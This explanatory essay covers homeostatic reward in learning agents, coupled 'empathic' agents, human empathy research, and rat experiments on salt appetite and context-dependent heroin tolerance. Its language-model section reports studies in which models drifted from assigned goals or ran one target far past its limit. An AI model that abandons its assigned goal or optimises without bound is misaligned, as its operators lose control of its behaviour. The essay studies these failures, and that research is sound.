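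A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in various environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents were again more robust, and their advantage persisted as the number of needs increased. The study attributes this to the exploration that separate needs produce and to the modules' more efficient representation of the problem. Both explanations concern how the agent divides up its task.

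Modularity can also help agents that have no homeostatic needs. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* tested agents on navigation tasks not seen in training, such as ones where the sensitivity of the controls had changed. Modular agents learned to rely more on their observations and less on their predictions, which helped when those predictions were out of date. Agents built as one undivided network still generalized worse, even after ten times the usual amount of extra training. This makes it more likely that modularity, rather than the homeostatic reward, accounts for much of what Dulberg and colleagues found.

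These results give some support to Solms's view that needs of different kinds can't be added. The modular agent adds scores for actions, but it keeps the needs separate until it chooses a move, which seems to protect the other needs when one goes wrong. However, a module that gives very large scores could override the rest every time. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a further learning agent could adjust the weight of each need according to circumstances, but that would bring back the problem of whether the right order of priorities generalizes.

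### Behaviour learned from drive alone

One study directly compares homeostatic and external reward, but on the more basic question of whether an agent learns to regulate itself. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes this work, by Yoshida and others, on a single agent that senses its surroundings, its own movements and its internal state. The agent receives a homeostatic reward with a penalty for moving. When the researchers instead rewarded it only for capturing food, it didn't learn to regulate itself.

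This result is what one would expect from the weeding robot's points scheme. It shows that homeostatic reward produces regulation where this external reward does not, but it doesn't show that the regulation continues when the environment changes. An external reward for keeping the internal state near its target would presumably have worked just as well.

Other studies have made the agent's situation more natural. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to feeding over long periods. In the model of Laurencon and colleagues, the environment can change with the seasons and the body with age, so the same action can come to have a different effect. Their agent senses only how far each level is from its set-point, much as a person feels hungry without knowing their blood glucose. Such an agent could be tested by changing its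 body after training. A proponent of the view that homeostatic values generalize would want to see the agent eat differently in old age before its earlier habits harmed it.

### Language models told to regulate themselves

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) told two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, that they were agents in a simulation and gave them readings of an imaginary body's energy level. At each step, the model chose how much to eat, random fluctuations raised or lowered the level, and the model received the new reading and a reward in text. Deviations from the target reduced the reward, except within a narrow band around it. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps.

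With one level to regulate, both models mostly kept it close to the target. With two, they often let one run away, although the two levels were independent and food was unlimited. In one run, GPT-4o mini began well and then started to eat more and more for the second level, which had a target of 100:

| Step | Amount eaten for the second level | First level, distance from target | Second level, distance from target |
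|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | −2 | +5 |
| 26 | 20 | −4 | +284 |
| 35 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The first level stayed within about 10 units of its target in the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose show from this run. So the model could still regulate, and it could apparently do so for one level while ignoring the other. In another run, the second level rose to 48 above its target, and the model correctly waited for it to come down. But when the level was still about 30 too high, the model began to eat 5 units for it at almost every step.

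Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover after going wrong. This is partly because the rules let a model raise a level by eating but gave it no way to lower one, so after a large excess it could only wait for the fluctuations to bring the level down. The fluctuations wouldn't have removed an excess of 284 in the time remaining. But the model could have stopped eating at any step and didn't. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the kinds of failure without reporting how often each occurred, so the results don't establish how likely a run was to fail.

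They offer several explanations. The model may copy its own recent actions, which are all in the conversation, and this would fit the steady increases of 5 late in the run. It may default to assuming that more of something always brings more reward. Or its training may have simply added different aims together, so that doing very well on one could make up for doing badly on another. The instructions may also have contributed, since the model was told to "optimise for the best rewards" and had to work out from the rewards that too much was bad.

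Pihlakas has argued that homeostatic goals are safer than open-ended ones because they have an upper limit. The runs show that giving an agent a limited goal doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay limited. They don't show that an agent with actual needs would behave this way. By Zare's test, these models had no needs, because a reading of 10,984 above target didn't affect their ability to produce the next answer, whereas an animal that overate like this would have had to stop.

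Both models date from 2024, and later ones do better on a related test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a simulated stock-trading job, where they could drift between making a profit and protecting the environment. They generally resisted pressure to abandon their assigned goal. But many drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted and whose earlier actions they could see. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering was notably good at switching when its goal changed. More explicit instructions helped some models but not others.

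The drift that these models inherited makes the copying explanation more plausible, since a record of bad decisions was enough to make more of them likely. In the homeostatic task, a designer might fix this by leaving out the history, because a model needed only the current readings to choose well. An agent that has to learn from experience what its food does would still need the history.

### What the simulations leave untested

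In all these simulations, a person kept the standard fixed. Dulberg and colleagues held the set-points at 5 throughout, and the language models' target remained at 100 while their behaviour diverged from it. The classifier's aim was always to match the current labels. None of these simulations tests whether an agent that could change its own standard would keep it.

The experiments are much more informative about whether behaviour continues to serve a standard. Modular agents kept serving theirs when one of their needs got stuck, and the homeostatic classifier did so by relearning quickly. The language models often failed to, even though their environment had not changed. To find out what homeostatic reward contributes, researchers would need to train two groups of otherwise identical agents, one rewarded for reducing drive and the other rewarded by an external score, in worlds where both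 rewards favour the same behaviour. They could then turn off learning in half of each group, change what the food does, and compare the four resulting groups.

These studies barely address what other people want. The classifier adapts to what its designers want when the labels change, but only because they keep giving it the correct labels. Dulberg and colleagues' agents are alone in their environment, so they could regulate themselves perfectly without learning anything about anyone else's needs.

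## Simulations that tie one agent's needs to another's

Giving a homeostatic agent a companion tests whether its concern for its own needs extends to another's. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, who also helped build the homeostatic classifier, did this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They took the idea from experiments in which a mesh separates two capuchin monkeys and only one can reach food. That monkey will often share it.

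### Sharing food in three small worlds

In the simplest environment, one agent (the possessor) has food, while the other (the partner) has none and can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and only food restores it. The possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass food to the partner, which restores the partner's. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

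A possessor that is rewarded only for reducing its own drive never gains by passing food. If its energy is high, eating keeps it high, while passing leaves a 10% risk of a drop. If its energy is low, eating restores it at once, while passing leaves it low. These outcomes don't depend on the partner's state, so seeing the partner's hunger gives the possessor no reason to help. The possessor also receives no penalty if the partner dies and the run ends early, because its reward depends only on falls in its own drive.

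Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions. In one, the possessor had no information about the partner and no stake in its welfare. In another, it could see the partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In the condition they call affective empathy, it couldn't see the partner's energy, but its reward came from a combined drive:

D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5

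This is homeostatic coupling. The last condition combined coupling with sight of the partner's energy.

Only the coupled possessors kept both agents alive for long. Those that couldn't see the partner passed food very often and gave the partner more than it needed. Those that could see the partner passed food more selectively, when its energy was low.

The other two environments require movement. The grid is a row of five squares with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right, so the possessor has to fetch food and carry it across. Energy is now a number with a set-point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step, a meal adds 0.1, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1. In the two-dimensional field, both agents can move and feed each other, but occasionally an accident leaves one unable to move until the other brings food. In both environments, helping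 again appeared only with coupling.

### Where the helping came from

An earlier version of this work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), calls the coupling term "hypothetical" and concludes that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis before they will help. The algebra supports this. Reward is the fall in drive, so using the combined drive gives the possessor its own reward plus half of its partner's. Researchers often add a partner's reward in this way for agents without any homeostatic needs, as Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) explain in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Homeostasis determines what is good for the partner, but the designers chose to make the possessor's reward depend on it.

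Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested the mechanism in a hand-built agent that plans but doesn't learn. The agent started with an energy of 0.55, its partner with 0.20, and there was one piece of food. Access to the partner's energy level alone didn't change the agent's choice. With coupling, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it at a coupling weight of about 0.91. The agent and its partner ended with energies of 0.79 and 0.19 without coupling, and 0.54 and 0.44 with it. When Sanyal disabled only the coupling, the helping stopped. But, as Sanyal acknowledges, information about the partner could affect this agent's decisions only through the coupling, so the uncoupled agent could not have turned out helpful.

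The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a less predetermined test. In any one round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) found that agents which learned to predict their partner but gave its payoff no weight did not come to cooperate. But planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that reciprocated. This gives some support to Christov-Moore and colleagues, who expect agents that depend on one another to protect one another if they look far enough ahead.

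The two-dimensional field seems to be evidence against them, since each agent there might one day need rescuing and the uncoupled agents still didn't help. But those agents gave very little weight to distant harms. An agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and with Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, a harm 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size.

Yoshida and Man trained new agents for each environment and tested them only in that environment, so none of their results measure transfer. In the grid, "carry food to the left end" and "feed the partner" produce the same behaviour, much as "go right" and "go to food" did in the corridor. Moving the partner would distinguish the two, but Yoshida and Man did not test this.

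When a possessor is coupled to a partner it can't see, the coupling affects only the possessor's reward. A frozen possessor would therefore keep delivering food at the usual rate even if the partner's appetite halved.

Sanyal did vary the conditions, in a corridor where the agent has to fetch food and carry it past a hazard to its partner. When living and moving used little energy, the agent helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1. When they used more and food supplied a different amount of energy, no tested weight led the agent to rescue its partner in the time available, and the partner starved even though the agent's concern for it was the same as before.

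### What the weight decides

The coupling weight is an exchange rate between the agent's needs and its partner's. The drive in the grid is the square of the energy shortage, so a meal of 0.1 does more good to whichever agent is hungrier. If we ignore the walk, these are the weights at which passing a meal becomes better than eating it:

| Possessor's shortage | Partner's shortage | Fall in drive if the possessor eats | Fall in drive if the partner eats | Possessor passes if the weight exceeds |
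|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |

With Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, the possessor passes the meal only in the first case. It gives up food when its partner's shortage is at least about twice its own, which seems a reasonable way to share. But a weight that works for meals may be far too low for larger sacrifices, such as the weeding robot letting the farmer scrap it.

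A high weight also has dangers. In Sanyal's corridor, the largest weight sharply increased the energy the agent used to help. Albarracin and colleagues found that when one player cared much more than the other, the less caring player systematically exploited the more caring one.

Their payoffs show how this happens. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Suppose an agent considers one round at a time and adds w times its partner's points to its own, regardless of how the partner has behaved. Against a partner it expects to defect, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is above 0.25. Against a partner it expects to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so it cooperates only if w is above 0.67. If w is 0.5, the agent would cooperate only with a partner it expects to defect.

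The form of an agent's concern for others matters as well as its size. In one of Mohamed and colleagues' games, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents rewarded for the others' average success collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that instead disliked inequality, and judged each other's prospects as well as past gains, shared the work and the apples almost equally but collected about 12% less. People might prefer either result, and having needs of one's own doesn't determine which to prefer.

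### Reading need from outward signs

In the experiments described so far, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's true energy level, either as something to observe or as part of its reward. Real agents have to infer this from behaviour. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy, as a face might show hunger. The possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression. This works because energy determines expression in exactly the same way in both agents.

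The researchers measured how many steps both agents survived in the grid, averaged over 20 runs. Where the table gives two figures, one is from a version in which the possessor received the partner's expression directly, and the other is from a version in which it received the decoded energy.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's state, no coupling | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
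| Coupling alone | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set-point and never eats reaches −1 after 333 steps, so survival of about 350 steps means it received essentially no help. Coupling increased survival about sixfold. Letting the agent see the partner's state as well may have increased it further, but this difference could be due to chance because the uncertainty is large (±558 steps for coupling alone and ±499 for the lower of the two figures for coupling and seeing combined).

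With an untrained decoder, the partner lived three to five times as long as without coupling, even though the decoder's random weights should have made its estimates of the partner's energy worthless. Yoshida and Man didn't see this in the simpler food-sharing environment. They suspect it has to do with energy being a continuous number in the grid, but leave it unexplained. A random decoder's output may still change smoothly as the partner eats. In some runs, feeding the partner would happen to lower the estimated drive, so the possessor would learn to help, while in others feeding would raise it. Results would then vary widely between runs, and they did, with uncertainties of about 800 steps. If this explanation is right, some of the helping in the grid depended on a chance correlation between feeding the partner and a lower estimated drive.

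### When the signs mislead

Suppose the partner is a different make of robot, and its expression at an energy of −0.8 looks like the possessor's at 0. The partner's true drive is 0.64, but the possessor estimates it as 0 and has no reason to bring food. As with the sweetener, the agent regulates an estimate, in this case of another agent's body.

Further learning may not correct the mistake, because the decoder trains only on the possessor's own energy and expression. It can become perfectly accurate about the possessor and still be wrong about the partner. The possessor would need some independent evidence of the partner's condition, such as whether it could still move.

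People can misread monkeys' faces by reading them the way they would read human ones. A macaque that bares its teeth looks as if it is smiling, but the expression signals distress or submission. Maréchal, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based human perception of facial expressions in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, asked 124 people to judge photographs of macaques' faces. People without experience of macaques had trouble doing better than chance at recognizing distressed, friendly and aggressive faces, even if they had just studied labelled examples. People who had worked with the animals for at least two months did better, because they had learned what the expressions mean from time with macaques rather than from their own faces.

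Smaller differences between agents may do less harm. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to judge how well the others were doing. When two of the five agents in the river game valued apples twice as much as the rest, this method still left the poorest agent better off than giving every agent access to the others' true rewards. Neither method led agents to give more apples to those who valued them more. But all the agents wanted apples, and the researchers accept that a model of one's own reward can't represent a partner that wants something else entirely.

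A partner can also fake need. If it always looks 0.8 short of energy, a possessor that learned to feed hungry-looking partners and has since stopped learning will keep feeding it. A possessor that is still learning is harder to fool, because if the partner's expression never changes, passing it food doesn't lower its estimated drive and so brings no reward. But if the partner looked a little better after each meal and then relapsed, a possessor with a weight of 0.5 would keep giving food away until its own shortage reached about 0.43, even though the partner needed nothing.

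Cuckoos do something similar. A cuckoo chick throws its hosts' eggs or young out of the nest, so it has the foster parents to itself. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) asked how one chick gets reed warblers to bring as much food as they would to a whole brood (*Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*). The chick's large size was not enough to explain this. According to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, its calls stimulate the parents as strongly as those of a whole brood of warblers. The warblers still care about hungry chicks and work hard to feed them, but they have lost their own young and are raising a cuckoo.

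### How far human empathy reaches

Machines that would care about others through their own feelings are usually modelled on people, so it matters whether human empathy extends to strangers and to large numbers of people. The evidence fairly consistently shows that it favours one's own group. *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* lists ethnicity, religion and political ideology among the differences that reduce empathy. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* links the reduction across political differences to how moral people judge the other person to be, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain it.

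This bias can shift. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review, describes experiments by Sheng and Han in which people's brains responded more strongly to pain on the faces of their own racial group. The response to other faces grew when participants attended to the person's pain or when the person was on their team. Deliberate attempts to widen empathy have had less success. Hasson and colleagues reported that people who came to believe that empathy is unlimited felt as much for outsiders as for their own group. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* describes an attempt to repeat this. The researchers changed what people believed about empathy, but could only lower empathy itself.

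The evidence on how the number of victims affects compassion is weaker. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reported that compassion may begin to decline with the second person in danger, though describing several people as a unit reversed the decline. A related claim, that people give more to an identified victim than to an anonymous one, hasn't held up well. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found in five studies with 7,996 people that identifying a victim affected people's feelings but not their donations.

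Defenders of empathy can reply that people also rely on reasoning and norms, which extend their concern. Moche and colleagues found some support for this. When they asked donors what they would give to help one person, and then what they would give to help many, the donors became more sensitive to the number in need. But *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that teaching people about their bias toward identified victims made them give less to those victims and no more to anyone else. This objection is weak, because FORRT's replication atlas, in an entry of the same title, records a later attempt that found no such bias. Norms can also work without much feeling, as when a hospital requires its nurses to treat strangers in order of urgency, however they feel about them.

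This reply is plausible for people, but it relies heavily on rules and arithmetic, which proponents of homeostatic values hoped to rely on less. A coupled machine would also need a rule for large numbers. If its designers add up the drives of 1,000 people at a weight of 0.5 each, those people together count 500 times as much as the machine. If they average the drives instead, one starving person's hunger counts 1/2,000 as much as the machine's own.

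## Animal experiments on new needs and learned regulation

Designers usually give simulated agents all their needs from the first step of training, but an animal can acquire a new need as an adult. Sodium shortage is useful for studying this because laboratory food contains enough sodium that a rat can live its whole life without running short.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. Each time one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of 9% salt solution through a tube in its mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall came with a sugar solution, and the third came with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned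 away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed, so the rats couldn't find out how salt tasted in their new condition. They went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever had come out.

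The rats treated the sugar lever as they had before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. So the injections hadn't simply made them restless or more interested in levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the rats may have learned from the sugar lever that levers can be worth approaching, but that wouldn't explain why they chose the salt lever.

Later that day the researchers gave the rats the 9% solution again, and the rats now responded mostly with the tongue movements they make to pleasant tastes. Given free access to a weaker 3% solution overnight, they drank an average of 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state.

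After five days with salt freely available, the rats' sodium was back to normal and they partly returned to avoiding the lever. They had last tasted the 9% solution while depleted, when they liked it, so rats guided by their latest experience would have kept approaching the lever. The pleasant tastings may still have had some lasting effect, since the avoidance didn't fully return.

This is the kind of evidence needed to support the stronger claim about generalization, because the rats responded correctly before learning anything in the new condition. It also fits drive reduction. A mouthful of brine takes a rat with enough sodium past its target, as a berry does for a weeding robot already at its target, but it brings a rat short of sodium closer to it.

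But nibbling the metal lever did nothing for the rats' sodium shortage, because the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. The rats valued the right thing, salt, but their behaviour got them none of it. Approaching a cue is more likely to help outside the laboratory. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that Kenyan elephants, after chewing salty rocks in a volcanic cave, follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain.

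Rats do less well when they have to choose an action by remembering what it earned. In some earlier experiments, newly salt-depleted rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it again while depleted. In others, they pressed more on a lever they associated with salt, drank more of an almond or banana flavour that had once come with it, or returned to the place where they had found it. Robinson and Berridge think the results depend on whether the animal has a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. If so, a new need immediately changes how attractive things are, but it doesn't reliably change an animal's plans.

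### The change in the brain

Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, had already found a matching change in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain that many reward signals pass through. They used tones instead of levers. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, report that during training, only the tone that predicted sugar made the neurons fire strongly. Once the rats were depleted of salt, and before they had tasted any more of it, the salt tone made the neurons fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone did. The responses to the sugar tone and to a tone that predicted nothing didn't increase.

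A rat can't walk up to a tone, so the neurons weren't just responding to the rat's approach. They also seem to contribute to the behaviour. *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking* (2017) reports that switching these neurons off with light made depleted animals worse at seeking a place they associated with salt.

Robinson and Berridge looked for traces of recent activity in the brains of 21 other rats. In most of the reward-related regions they examined, activity was highest when a depleted rat encountered the salt lever. Depletion alone had a weaker effect or none. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that the brain uses both the lever and the rat's bodily state to work out the lever's value when the rat encounters it.

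### Stored and recomputed values

In the standard theory of how animals learn from reward, the brain stores a single value for each cue and adjusts it a little after every outcome, as the weeding robot adjusted its estimate of a berry. Suppose a rat's stored value for the salt lever is −1, salt is now worth +1 to it, and the learning rate is 10%. The stored value rises to −0.8 after one tasting and takes seven to rise above zero. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt at its new value, so a single stored value can't explain what they did.

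The alternative is that the rat remembers what the lever leads to and re-evaluates that outcome according to its current state. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have remembered the salty taste itself, separately from how unpleasant it had been. But the rats had only ever found that taste disgusting, so some further process must make the remembered taste good when sodium is low.

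Zhang and colleagues propose that the body's state adds to the learned value of the reward:

current value = learned value + log κ

Here κ is the strength of the relevant appetite, which equals 1 when the animal is in the same state as during training. In one of their simulations, the learned value of a salt cue falls to about −1.3. If κ rises to 5, adding its logarithm, about 1.6, makes the cue slightly attractive. Multiplying by κ would make the cue several times more repulsive, so an appetite that only amplified existing values couldn't produce the reversal.

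Reversing the sign of the learned value would make the cue attractive but would put salt solutions in the wrong order. If weak, medium and strong solutions were worth −1, −2 and −3, the strong solution, which had been the most disgusting, would become the best. Adding 4 to each value gives 3, 2 and 1, which preserves the order.

The formula describes the reversal without explaining why a lack of sodium should raise κ for salt in particular. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, deal with this more explicitly. Their simulated agent learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights it by the current need:

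value of lever = (need for salt × salt expected) + (need for sugar × sugar expected)

Suppose the salt lever predicts 1 unit of salt and no sugar. If the weight on salt is normally −1 but becomes +1 when sodium is low, the lever's value immediately changes from −1 to +1 too, without any relearning. The sugar lever's value stays the same.

This agent keeps separate records but doesn't imagine the salt or plan ahead, so the rats' behaviour doesn't prove that they foresaw the taste. On either account, though, the rats must have learned, when salt was merely unpleasant, that the lever predicted it, because a record of only "bad" would have left them nothing to re-evaluate.

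This is a problem for the formal theory of drive-based reward. Millidge and colleagues point out that models in the tradition of Keramati and Gutkin make reward depend on the body's state but learn only one overall value for each situation. When a need changes, such an agent has to experience the reward again before its values update. Drive-reduction reward alone therefore doesn't reproduce the best animal evidence for transfer, and how the agent stores what it has learned matters at least as much.

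Giving the agent its internal state as an input doesn't guarantee the right response either, because the agent may need to experience salt while depleted before it learns how depletion changes salt's value. The hungry agent in the corridor had this problem, since its energy had never fallen below 90 in training. Separate records avoid the problem by building in how a need affects value, so the agent doesn't have to learn this.

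Separate records also take little memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, Millidge and colleagues' agent stored 108 numbers. An alternative method, which records how often each square leads to each of the others, stored 1,296 and performed about equally well. But the larger record works for any new reward, while separate records cover only needs that somebody listed in advance. In their simulation of the salt experiment, Millidge and colleagues assume that the record for salt is "hardwired".

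Animals don't always recompute values, even for familiar foods. Dayan and Berridge describe experiments in which a cue for food continued to motivate animals, especially heavily trained ones, after researchers had made the food worthless to them. Cues that predict food only indirectly, through another cue, are also slower to lose their appeal. This persistence resembles the automatic habits that Solms regards as the aim of learning, and suggests that long practice can make an animal's behaviour less responsive to its needs.

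### Needs that evolution prepared for

Sodium shortage was outside these rats' own experience but well within that of their species. Wild animals often run short of sodium, and when they do, two hormones act on the brain to produce an appetite for salt. The injections switched this system on. A depleted rat's brain releases dopamine even the first time it tastes salt.

Salt may also be an unusually favourable case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution normally suppressed rats' licking and lowered their dopamine neurons' activity below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the rats licked eagerly and the neurons responded more strongly than they had to sugar. The researchers know of no other food that can act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state. If they are right, the best evidence for transfer comes from a need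 that evolution had prepared rats especially well to meet.

Even this appetite depends on an estimate of the salt's effect. A lever that predicted lithium chloride, the sodium-free salt in Duriez and colleagues' simulations, would presumably have attracted the rats just as quickly.

Rats have no comparable appetite for thiamine (vitamin B1), so they have to learn which food contains it. Rodgers and Rozin (1966) found that rats that had become deficient on one diet always preferred a new food. This is usually sensible, since the familiar diet made them ill. But when the researchers added thiamine to the old diet and left it out of the new one, the rats still chose the new food at first and took three or four days to switch back.

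Zahorik and Maier gave thiamine-deficient rats a particular taste while correcting the deficiency. The rats came to prefer that taste both to tastes they associated with the deficiency and to new ones, and the preference persisted after they had recovered. In this respect the preference resembled a stored value, whereas the salt lever lost much of its appeal once rats had enough sodium.

A taste that attracts rats because it once accompanied recovery is a learned proxy for thiamine. If someone removed the thiamine but kept the flavour, the rats would probably keep eating the food until they became ill again. They would then have to slowly learn again which food helps.

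Still, thiamine-deficient rats do better than the corridor agent, which kept pushing against a wall as it starved. The rats' tendency to abandon a familiar diet and try new foods when they feel ill is probably inherited too, but it isn't specific to one nutrient. It makes an animal search when its usual behaviour has stopped working, even if the animal can't detect what it lacks.

A designer could try something similar with the weeding robot. Its energy meter doesn't register rust, but a general measure of how well its motors respond would fall as they rusted, and the robot could then change its routine. This would work only if a better routine existed and the damage came slowly enough for the robot to find it. A rat with a vitamin deficiency has days to experiment, but a person who enters a nitrogen-filled tank has only a few breaths in which to react.

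### How drug tolerance depends on place

A body can also prepare for a disturbance before it arrives, which is a form of allostasis. When an animal has learned this preparation from its surroundings, it can fail in different ones.

Heroin and morphine relieve pain and slow breathing. With repeated use, the same dose has less effect, which is called tolerance. Siegel (1977), in *Morphine Tolerance Acquisition as an Associative Process*, argued that tolerance is partly learned. Most theories at the time attributed it to changes caused by the drug, such as less sensitive brain receptors. Siegel proposed that an animal also learns which surroundings and procedures come before the drug, and that these cues trigger a response that opposes the drug's effect.

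Researchers can observe this learned response by giving an animal a placebo injection with the usual cues. After repeated doses of insulin, which lowers blood sugar, the placebo raises the animal's blood sugar, although results with very large doses conflict. After several doses of morphine, rats become more sensitive to pain when they get a placebo with the usual cues.

Siegel also tested whether the response fades when the cues stop predicting the drug. In one experiment, 23 rats had six daily injections of morphine, then a gap of 12 days, then six more injections. During the gap, some rats stayed in their home cages, while the others went through the usual procedure each day with salt water instead of morphine. Afterwards, the rats that had stayed in their cages were still tolerant, but those injected with salt water had lost much of their tolerance, although both groups had received the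 same amount of morphine at the same times. If tolerance depended only on exposure to the drug, the groups should have been equally tolerant.

The theory implies that a dose an animal can survive in one place could kill it in another. Suppose a dose slows breathing by 60 units, and any drop of more than 50 is fatal. In the usual room, the body has learned to prepare for the drug with a response that speeds breathing by 40 units, so the net drop is 20. In another room, the body doesn't prepare, so the same dose causes the full drop of 60 and kills the animal.

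Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, tested this on rats. Two groups had 15 injections of heroin, one every other day, with the dose rising from 1 to 8 mg per kg of body weight. On the days between, they had injections of dextrose, a harmless sugar solution. Some rats had heroin in the colony where they lived and dextrose in a separate room with constant white noise, and the others had the reverse.

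Every rat then received 15 mg per kg of heroin, nearly twice the highest dose any of them had received before. One group got it in the room where they had always received heroin, and another in the room where they had always received dextrose. A control group had previously received only dextrose, in both rooms.

| Earlier injections | Place of the final dose | Number of rats | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
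| Heroin and dextrose | Room where they had had heroin | 37 | 32.4% |
| Heroin and dextrose | Room where they had had dextrose | 42 | 64.3% |
| Dextrose only | Either room | 28 | 96.4% |

Rats with the same experience of heroin were therefore about twice as likely to die in the room where they had received dextrose as in the room where they had received heroin. Siegel and colleagues ran the experiment six times, and the rats tested in the dextrose room had the higher death rate each time. The rooms themselves don't explain the difference, because each was the heroin room for some rats and the dextrose room for others. Similar experiments in rats or mice with alcohol and the sedative pentobarbital have also found more deaths after a change of place.

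About half of the protection carried over to the other room. Compared with the control group, previous heroin use lowered the death rate by 64 percentage points in the usual room and by 32 points in the other. Lasting changes in the body that don't depend on cues may explain some of this carryover, as may cues that were the same in both rooms, such as the handling and the injection itself.

The rats had already received about 15 dextrose injections in the room where more of them died, so they had good reason to expect no drug there. A completely unfamiliar room might have had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that regulation can fail when a learned prediction is wrong, but it is less informative about places where an animal has no prediction.

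Siegel and colleagues also counted deaths but did not measure how the rats' bodies prepared for the drug. The experiments on pain and blood sugar make a learned counter-response the most plausible explanation, but it is still an inference that such a response protected the rats' breathing.

### Overdoses in unfamiliar places

Some human deaths fit the same pattern. Gerevich and colleagues described a man, K.J., who had used heroin for about four years and usually injected at home with his wife. In January 1999, the couple decided to stop. K.J. bought heroin anyway and died after injecting it alone in a public toilet, where he had never used it before. The dose was about the same as the day before, and the morphine in his blood was a fraction of what would normally kill an experienced user. Other people who had bought from the same dealer that day were unharmed, and the examination found no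 sign of other drugs.

Siegel's *Pavlovian conditioning and heroin overdose* reported on overdose survivors in Newark, New Jersey, and a later study interviewed survivors in Barcelona. In both studies, most of the overdoses happened in unfamiliar settings. Siegel and Ellsworth's *Pavlovian conditioning and death from apparent overdose of medically prescribed morphine* described a patient who died after receiving his usual dose in a new environment. This case is useful because a prescribed dose is much less uncertain than one bought on the street.

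This evidence is weak on its own. Survivors were recalling events that ended in unconsciousness, and accounts of the deaths came partly from other people. To know whether an unfamiliar place increases the risk, one would also need to know how often people inject in such places without harm. A person who injects somewhere unusual may also be in a hurry, or alone with nobody to call for help, as K.J. was.

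Blood tests from Detroit add a little support. About three-quarters of people who had died of a heroin overdose there had no more morphine in their blood than heroin users who had been murdered. This suggests that the dose often isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the setting explains the rest. Researchers can't ethically test this by giving people dangerous doses in different rooms, so the evidence for a causal effect comes mainly from the animal experiments.

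### What transferred and what didn't

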